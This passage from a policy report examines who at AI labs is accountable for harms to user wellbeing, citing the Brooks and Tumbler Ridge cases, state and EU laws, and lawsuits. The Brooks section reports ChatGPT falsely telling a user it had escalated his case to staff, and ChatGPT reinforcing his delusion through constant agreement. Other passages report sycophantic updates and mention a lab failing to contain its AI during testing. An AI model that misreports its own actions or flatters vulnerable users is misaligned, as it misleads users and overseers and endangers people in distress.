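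That one-hour aim would be hard to meet with an inaccurate detector. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had a trusted contact and the detector had 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would flag about 540 of them an hour. At five minutes each, OpenAI would need 45 people reading at all times, which would take about 250 reviewers on the 30-hour schedule. OpenAI describes its team as small, so either few people have signed up or its threshold for flagging users is much higher. It does not appear to have published how many alerts it sends or how often it meets its one-hour target.

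An adult who has not chosen a contact depends largely on what ChatGPT says, and a helpline works only if the user calls it. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had repeatedly suggested that he call a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family, according to Khaleej Times.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) contrasted this with a human therapist, who would have had to report that a suicidal patient was in danger. The comparison has limits, because a therapist has met the patient and can ask questions before deciding, while a reviewer at OpenAI may have only a transcript. In September 2025 the company was considering an exception for teenagers and working out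 when to contact emergency services, for instance if a life was in immediate danger and it could not reach a parent.

OpenAI's published steps don't include a staff member speaking to the user. That may be wise, since someone who is already paranoid could find it frightening to hear from a stranger who has read their chats. But somebody should have the authority to decide when a user needs more than an automatic message.

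The table shows how a lab could set its thresholds, using the owners from the responsibility table for emotional reliance. The time limits are suggestions.

| What the signs suggest | Who decides | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness or loneliness, with no sign of danger | Software | The model answers with care and may suggest other support | Immediately |
| A delusion or dependence that grows over several weeks | Software, with trained reviewers checking a sample | A safer model takes over, challenges the belief and suggests a break | Same day |
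| Suicidal planning, or mania that could lead to an accident | Clinical lead on duty | The user gets crisis support, and a parent or trusted contact gets an alert if there is one | One hour |
| Imminent danger to someone else | Clinical lead, with advice from a lawyer | The lab calls the police where the user is | Immediately |

The head of trust and safety should also count these cases every week and send the figures to the named executive and the head of post-training, because an alert may help one user but doesn't change the model everyone else is using. The lab should decide in advance how large an increase would lead it to change the system prompt, withdraw an update or retrain the model, so that staff don't have to argue about it while cases are rising.

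### Allan Brooks and the report that ChatGPT never sent

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, tried to report his own case to OpenAI. Over about three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Brooks broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He gave the full transcript to Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, who published an analysis in October 2025.

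When Brooks realised that the discovery was false, he told ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that it also told him that phrases such as "I'm in distress" automatically triggered a critical flag and that OpenAI's staff would review the session by hand. But ChatGPT could neither send a conversation for review nor see whether an automatic system had flagged it. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it hadn't.

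Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team directly. After several automated messages, he reached a person. He described the psychological harm and included parts of the conversation, but the replies were mostly generic. One explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. According to Adler, nobody passed the case to the trust and safety team.

Adler then tested whether software could have caught the problem. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers for emotional wellbeing in March 2025, two months before Brooks's delusion. Adler ran some of them on a sample of 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Zeff noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI was using such classifiers at the time.

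Adler's result shows that the classifiers could detect the signs in this conversation, but not that they would have picked it out from millions of others. He already knew Brooks had become delusional. If ChatGPT agreed just as readily with people planning a birthday party, a high score for agreement would be a poor indicator of danger. To find out, OpenAI would need to run the same classifiers on a random sample of ordinary long conversations and compare the scores.

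The failure to respond to Brooks's complaints is clear without statistics. He identified himself, described the harm and supplied the evidence, so OpenAI didn't need a detector to find his case. A lab can fix this cheaply by training support staff to send any report of psychological harm to a clinical reviewer. This may be harder if AI handles much of the support, and OpenAI had recently said it wanted to rebuild its support service around AI.

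An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. The spokesperson mentioned professional help, stronger safeguards and breaks, but not the false claim about escalation or the support team. Several teams would have had to act on this case. The people who train the model could have taught it to be honest about what it can do, the product team could have given users a working way to report a conversation, and support staff could have passed the complaint on. Without one owner for the whole case, each team could fix its part, or fail to, without anyone checking.

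### Tumbler Ridge and the account that OpenAI banned

OpenAI's staff did escalate the other case, but they disagreed about what to do next. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations that described gun violence. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company did not alert them.

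This case concerned violence to others, which isn't usually considered a user wellbeing harm. It still tested the lab's escalation process, because the lab had to detect a worrying conversation, get it to someone qualified and decide whether the danger justified telling someone outside the lab. The two kinds of harm can also occur together. Axios cites a report of a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions.

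OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, dated 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then examined it, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before contacting the police. She said the company had to weigh public safety against the privacy of its users, the vast majority of whom use ChatGPT responsibly.

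O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement about its criteria some months earlier. It no longer expected a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before treating the risk as imminent. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company promised a direct contact with Canadian police, periodic checks of its automated thresholds and better detection of banned users who return. The suspect had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the suspect's name.

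If OpenAI relaxed its criteria before the shooting, as O'Leary's wording suggests, it could have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. She did not say whether it did. A lab should recheck serious old cases whenever it changes a threshold, because someone whom staff judged to be just below the old threshold may be above the new one.

A ban also makes it harder for the lab to monitor someone who may be dangerous, because they can open another account or plan elsewhere. Reviewers should therefore decide on the ban and the referral separately, and record when someone will next review the case.

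No public account names the person who had the final say in June 2025. A dozen people can usefully contribute to a hard decision, but the research on diffused responsibility suggests that one of them should have to make and sign it. A named decision-maker might also have kept the account private, but would have had to write down what evidence would change their mind, and reviewers could have looked for that evidence later.

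### The case against reporting more

After the shooting, Canadian politicians pressed OpenAI to report more. Solomon said Canadians expected AI companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Altman apologised to the town in April, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but grossly insufficient.

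Far more people write about violence than commit it. Suppose a lab bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent content and one of those users later attacks someone. A referral rule loose enough to catch that person in advance might also send the police to thousands of people who were writing fiction, venting anger or describing intrusive thoughts. Officers who receive thousands of weak reports may take less notice of a strong one. OpenAI has not published how many accounts it bans for violence or refers to the police, so outsiders can't judge whether it refers too many users or too few.

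A police visit can be dangerous, especially for someone who is psychotic. Nolan describes the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders who came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. In April 2025 his father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. OpenAI did not make the call, and Taylor had told ChatGPT that he meant to provoke the police, but a lab that reports a delusional user could set off similar events while knowing less about the person than a parent does.

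OpenAI may not know where a user is, so heise online asked whether the company would contact police near the user or near its own headquarters. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also hide the thoughts that most need an answer.

For suicidal users, these arguments favour OpenAI's general approach of alerting someone the user has chosen, with the police as a last resort. They are weaker for threats to others, because the possible victims have not consented to the risk. The best way to set the threshold for referring such threats would be to test it on a mix of the June 2025 conversations and those from 50 other banned accounts. A lab could remove the names and have reviewers who don't know the outcomes apply the new criteria. The criteria would look reasonable if the reviewers referred the June account and two or three others, but would be too broad if they referred 40. O'Leary's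 statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is less informative, because she already knew what had happened.

### How to review a serious case

Once a lab has dealt with the immediate danger, it should find out why its safeguards failed after any death or hospital stay linked to its chatbot, and after some near misses. Brooks, for example, recovered, but his case exposed more faults in OpenAI's procedures than some fatal cases might.

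The reviewers start with a timeline of what each person knew, what each system detected and what they each did. It should include the periods when nothing happened. For Tumbler Ridge, the timeline would cover the eight months between the ban and the shooting, including the date the second account opened and any reason the system for catching returning users missed it. To limit hindsight bias, reviewers should record only what people knew at the time.

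They then look for causes beyond the last decision. The employees who debated the June account were applying a threshold that someone else had approved, so a review should cover more than whether they chose wrongly. It should establish who wrote the threshold, whether anyone had tested it on past cases and why nobody planned to look at the account again. It should still name the people who made these choices, for the reasons Thompson gave.

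Each cause needs a fix with one owner and a date. The table shows what a review of the Brooks case might have produced. The owners and dates are invented, but the failures are the ones Adler described.

| What went wrong | Fix | Owner and deadline | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT claimed to have reported the conversation | Train the model to say that it can't, and to give the user a route that works | Head of post-training, before the next release | Ask every new model to report itself in hundreds of different ways |
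| Support staff sent generic replies | Send every report of psychological harm to a clinical reviewer | Head of trust and safety, two weeks | Submit realistic test complaints without warning and time the response |
| ChatGPT reinforced the delusion for three weeks | Run the wellbeing classifiers on long conversations | Head of trust and safety, one month | Compare scores for known delusional conversations with scores for ordinary ones |
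| Nobody connected the complaints with the conversation | Keep one record for each serious case, with all messages and alerts | Clinical lead, one month | Auditors pick 20 cases and look for missing information |

The later check is needed because completing a task may not solve the problem. A head of post-training may accurately report that the team retrained the model, but the new model may still make the same false claim when a user phrases the request differently. Internal audit should close an item only when the check succeeds, and repeat the check after about six months in case a later update has undone the fix.

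O'Leary's letter includes parts of such a review. She gave a short timeline and identified the referral criteria and the detection of returning users as things to improve. She did not name an owner or a deadline for any of the promised fixes. OpenAI may have a fuller internal review than this letter to a minister. The company's published review of the GPT-4o update was more detailed about causes, but it also left out who had approved the release.

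Outsiders should read published reviews with some caution. Raicu quotes Adler's warning that AI companies tend to share information that suggests they have mental health problems under control. A lab could partly address this concern by having its auditors and an outside clinician write the review, and by publishing the results of later checks even when a fix has failed. It would have to protect the user's privacy, and its lawyers may object during a lawsuit. The lab could then publish the general causes and fixes without describing the person.

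### David Robinson's objection to trial and error

Even a good review usually begins after someone has been harmed. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in autumn 2026, thinks the company has relied on learning this way for too long. He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

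In an essay published by The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson criticised OpenAI's "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He says this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop a single human mistake from causing a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

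OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. A spokesperson added that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, which supports its claim that it holds models back.

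Robinson's main examples involved AI agents, not users in distress. They were the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI's failure to contain its AI during testing. His argument applies less completely to user wellbeing. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for sycophancy before release instead of learning about it from the public. But nobody can fully simulate how a year of daily companionship affects a lonely person, so labs will discover some of these effects only after people have used the product.

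OpenAI's reply also applies poorly to wellbeing harms, because a model can become more harmful without becoming more capable. Holding back powerful models would not have prevented the April 2025 update, which made OpenAI's model more flattering.

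## What regulators, laws and courts ask of the responsible person

Most chatbot laws set duties for a company and let it decide who carries them out. US state officials have asked AI companies to name the executives responsible, and a new California law requires auditors to check whether such people have any power. European and British rules also call for named or independent officers, though mainly for other services and risks.

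### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and several makers of companion apps (Attorneys General, 2025). According to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix 'Delusion' Outputs by Chatbots* (2025), 42 attorneys general signed. They were worried about sycophantic and "delusional" answers. By "delusional" they meant false or likely to mislead the user, including answers that make a chatbot seem human.

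They asked for 16 changes. Each company should name executives responsible for these outputs and for product releases, judge staff and leaders partly on safety results "instead of just user growth or revenue", and "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety". They also asked for a recall procedure, a public incident log, outside audits that regulators can read, and protection for employees who raise concerns.

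The letter's requests about executives and revenue are hard to satisfy together, because the executives who can hold back a release usually also have to increase revenue. The letter does not resolve this conflict. A company could also make one person responsible for outputs and another for releases, and still have nobody responsible for the overall result.

Joint letters like this have no legal force, but they document that the companies were warned, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out. The attorneys general argued that existing laws on defective products and deceptive practices may apply. They cited OpenAI's account of its failed GPT-4o update to show that developers knew of the danger. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes.

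### The FTC's questions about who decided

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer detailed questions about their chatbots. The orders are part of a study, not a specific enforcement action, according to *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025). Anthropic and Microsoft did not receive orders.

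The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires a company to describe, for each version of a chatbot, the harms it looked for before release, the limits it used and the job title of whoever approved the launch. The company must list the safeguards it considered and explain why it rejected any of them. It must also report how many staff work on trust and safety and on user engagement, and describe its plans to make people chat more often or for longer. The order does not require the company to appoint a responsible person, but honest answers would show whether it had appointed one.

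The FTC also wants every document since January 2022 about harms that employees raised, including Slack messages. At OpenAI, this should include the Slack channel about GPT-4o's flattery and the stalled proposal for break reminders.

The FTC publishes confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so outsiders may never learn who approved a particular launch, even if a final report describes how companies usually approve them.

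### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first law on companion chatbots, does not require companies to name a responsible person. It requires a company to have a protocol to stop its chatbot producing suicide and self-harm content, and to refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to crisis services. From July 2027, the company must also report each year how many referrals it made. That number won't show whether anyone is doing this work well, since it could rise if detection improved or if more users were in distress.

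The law covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. That probably includes ChatGPT and Claude, although their makers do not sell them mainly as companions. New York's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), has a narrower definition. It applies to systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, including by asking unprompted questions about feelings, and exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general assistant could argue that New York's law doesn't cover its product. New York also requires a crisis protocol and does not name a responsible officer.

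California came closer to a test of ownership with Senate Bill 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine (California Senate, *A Victory for Children*). From July 2027, a company that lets under-18s use a companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified version. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from excessively flattering children or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. The bill defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes how the chatbot works or performs (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). This would probably include a change like the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

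Independent auditors must first check a company's compliance by 2029, and then every two years. Their report must assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for its safety controls, so naming someone without giving them authority should not be enough. A responsible officer must also confirm that the summary sent to the attorney general is accurate, but that officer need not be the person accountable for the chatbot.

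The audit has large gaps. It concerns only children, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. A company that bars children altogether also avoids the audit, as Anthropic probably would with claude.ai. The full report is confidential, and the public gets only a high-level summary.

Adam's Law also repeals the earlier law's duties towards minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties start in July, so minors appear to lose these protections for the first half of 2027.

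Business groups opposed the bill while it was in the legislature. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called its requirements overly prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said they would cost startups disproportionately. The revenue exemption helps with the second complaint, but it lets a small companion app go without an audit for years even if children use it heavily.

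New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that prohibits 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for under-18s from 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The prohibited features include flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot has a real relationship with the child. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said the broad wording left it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Somebody at each company will have to decide where that line falls before the attorney general does, and if no one person is responsible for the decision, different teams may draw it in different places.

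### European and British rules

The EU's Digital Services Act treats users' wellbeing as a company-wide responsibility. The largest online platforms and search engines must assess whether their services could seriously harm people's physical and mental wellbeing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also have a compliance function independent of their operations. Its head reports directly to the management body, which must approve any decision to remove that person. The person responsible for user wellbeing at an AI lab would benefit from the same protection.

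These duties apply only after the European Commission formally designates a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. The Commission's public list shows whether ChatGPT has been designated. If a designation covered only search, a lonely user's conversations with ChatGPT could fall outside it.

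Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to allocating responsibility for systemic risks. They agree to say who oversees these risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the owners, and who provides independent assurance, and to give those people adequate resources. This division resembles the three lines of defence. But the code's default risks are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so a company could fill every role without making anyone responsible for emotional reliance.

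Ofcom, the British regulator, recommends in its codes under the Online Safety Act that companies name a person accountable to their most senior governing body for duties on illegal content and children's safety. The Act was written for search and for services where users share content with each other, so as it stood in 2025, it might not cover a chatbot that only talked privately with one user. Even for a service the Act covers, the named person might not be responsible when a chatbot encourages an adult's delusion, because a reply that encourages a harmless-sounding false belief is usually legal.

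| Rule | Who is covered | Who must be responsible | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter | 13 AI companies | Named executives for harmful outputs and releases | None directly; states can sue under existing laws |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Nobody specified | Injured users can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California Adam's Law | Companion chatbots open to under-18s | Senior staff, whose power auditors assess | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional; families can also sue |
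| New York, 2025 | Chatbots designed as companions | Nobody specified | $15,000 a day |
| New York, 2026 | Companion chatbots used by under-18s | No officer mentioned in press reports | $25,000 civil penalty; the state can also seek damages or closure of the chatbot |
| EU Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines | Independent head of compliance | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most advanced models that sign it | People who oversee, own, monitor and check systemic risks | The code is voluntary; breaches of the AI Act can cost 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
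| UK Online Safety Act | User-to-user and search services | A person accountable to the top governing body | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) gives the $25,000 figure. The American penalties differ more than they first appear to. A full year of violations under New York's 2025 law could cost a company about $5.5 million, which is little for a large lab, while a single negligent violation of Adam's Law that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million.

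### What the lawsuits have revealed

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, four months after their son's death. The defendants included Sam Altman and up to ten employees the family could not yet name. The parents alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm without ending a conversation or alerting anyone. They also alleged that OpenAI had cut GPT-4o's safety testing to a week so that it could launch the model before a Google event. In October they added a claim that the company had loosened its written rules on how its models should respond to suicidal users.

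In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. It said that Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The two accounts of the conversations are compatible in one respect, because software could have flagged hundreds of messages and the model could have suggested a helpline a hundred times without anyone at OpenAI learning of the case. If that happened, the detector worked, and the important decision was the earlier one about what a flag should trigger. OpenAI's records should show who made that decision, and its launch schedule and test logs would help settle the allegation that testing was rushed.

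Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Levy reports that they accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. Florida, whose attorney general had signed the December letter, had already sued in June.

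A deception claim depends partly on how a company's public statements differed from what its staff knew. These cases could therefore reveal internal warnings and who received them, or they could end in settlements that keep both private.

OpenAI has admitted outside court that releasing the flattering GPT-4o update was the wrong call, and in August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It did not concede in either statement that ChatGPT caused a death, and it did not identify who made any decision.

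Court findings are much rarer. The attorneys general cited a May 2025 order in a case against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida. The judge let most of the claims proceed, but at that stage a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the order did not establish what Character.AI's staff knew or did.

### Whether outside evaluators look at wellbeing

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators closer access in late 2026, but it is unclear whether the evaluators' assignments include user wellbeing. Access to a company's models and staff is of little use for assessing wellbeing harms if the evaluators' agreed task is to look for sabotage or cyberattack skills.

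Transluce's August 2026 study examined wellbeing but tested only the models' responses. To test how a lab assigns responsibility for wellbeing, an evaluator would also have to read launch decisions and interview the people involved, including anyone whose objections were overruled. Auditors under Adam's Law will have to do something similar, but only where children are concerned.

Before relying on an evaluator, an outsider should ask for the written scope of the work, check whether it mentions emotional reliance, delusions or self-harm, and ask who can remove passages from the report. The attorneys general wanted outside researchers to be able to publish without the company's approval. This freedom matters most when a finding concerns a senior executive.

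### Documents an outsider should request

The FTC's questions are a good model for finding out whether someone at a company is really responsible for user wellbeing harms. Regulators can compel answers, and people who sue can ask a court to compel them. Journalists, investors and business customers can only ask, but they can learn something from which documents a company refuses to provide.

| Document | What it should show | Warning sign |
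|---|---|---|
| The owner's appointment letter and reporting line | A named person, a start date and a written power to delay releases | The person can only "advise" or "influence" |
| Approval records for the last five model updates | Who approved each one, the limits set beforehand and the test results | Different people approve each update, or the limits appear after the results |
| Safeguards that staff proposed and the company rejected | Who refused each one, and why | Proposals that lapsed without a decision |
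| Performance targets and bonus rules for the owner and the heads of product and post-training | Safety results that affect pay | Targets for daily use, with none for harm |
| The owner's budget requests for two years | Enough money for tests and clinicians | The product team decides what the owner can spend |
| Concerns that employees raised, and the replies | A dated answer from someone with authority | Long Slack discussions with no outcome |
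| Reviews of serious cases | A fix, an owner and a later check | Promises with no name attached |
| The company's reply to the attorneys general | The executives it named in January 2026 | Those people have left and nobody has replaced them |

Companies have fair reasons to withhold some of this, since the records may contain users' private conversations, trade secrets or legal advice. But job titles are often enough to test whether the arrangement works, and a company can remove users' details from a case review without hiding who made the decisions.

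The requester should choose which decisions to examine, because the company would probably offer one that went well. A useful sample would include an update that caused complaints, a feature that staff proposed but never got, and a launch soon after a reorganisation. For the GPT-4o update, the approval record, the testers' objections and the owner's file should all lead to the same person. If they lead to three people who each thought another was deciding, the decision had no owner at the time, even if the company's responsibility table names one.

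Requests like these may make employees stop writing down their doubts for fear that lawyers will read them, and then a tester's warning never reaches anyone. Protecting employees who raise concerns, as the attorneys general have asked, would help a little. It would help more if courts and regulators treated a documented objection, with a reasoned answer, as evidence of care. A company that considered a warning and made a defensible mistake should be better off than one that kept no records.

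### The risk of a scapegoat

Naming an officer makes it easier to blame someone who could not have prevented the harm. A company might give the title to a policy manager, let the product team overrule that person for two years, and then announce the manager's resignation after a death. The public would blame the manager, and the people who made the decisions would keep their jobs. Thompson saw the same danger in overseers without power.

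One approach is to base liability on control instead of job title. The January draft of New York's 2026 law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have let injured people sue any individual who had "the authority to control" a company's compliance or effectively controlled it. That wording would have covered a chief executive who ignored a wellbeing officer. But Levy's report on the signed law mentions suits by the attorney general against developers, not against individuals.

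Personal liability also has drawbacks. An officer who could lose their savings over one missed case might order the chatbot to end every sad conversation, which would harm people it was helping. Good candidates might refuse the job, leaving it to someone who did not understand the risk or had little to lose. British law uses a narrower form. When Ofcom demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager, who can commit an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure it complies. This is much fairer than holding the manager responsible for every outcome among millions of users, because the manager can control whether they take those steps.

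For user wellbeing, a sensible rule would hold officers personally responsible for hiding evidence, lying to a regulator or ignoring a serious warning, and make the company pay for harm that happened despite reasonable care. The officer would need direct access to the board and protection from dismissal for an honest objection. A chief executive who launched a model over that objection should answer for the launch instead of the officer.
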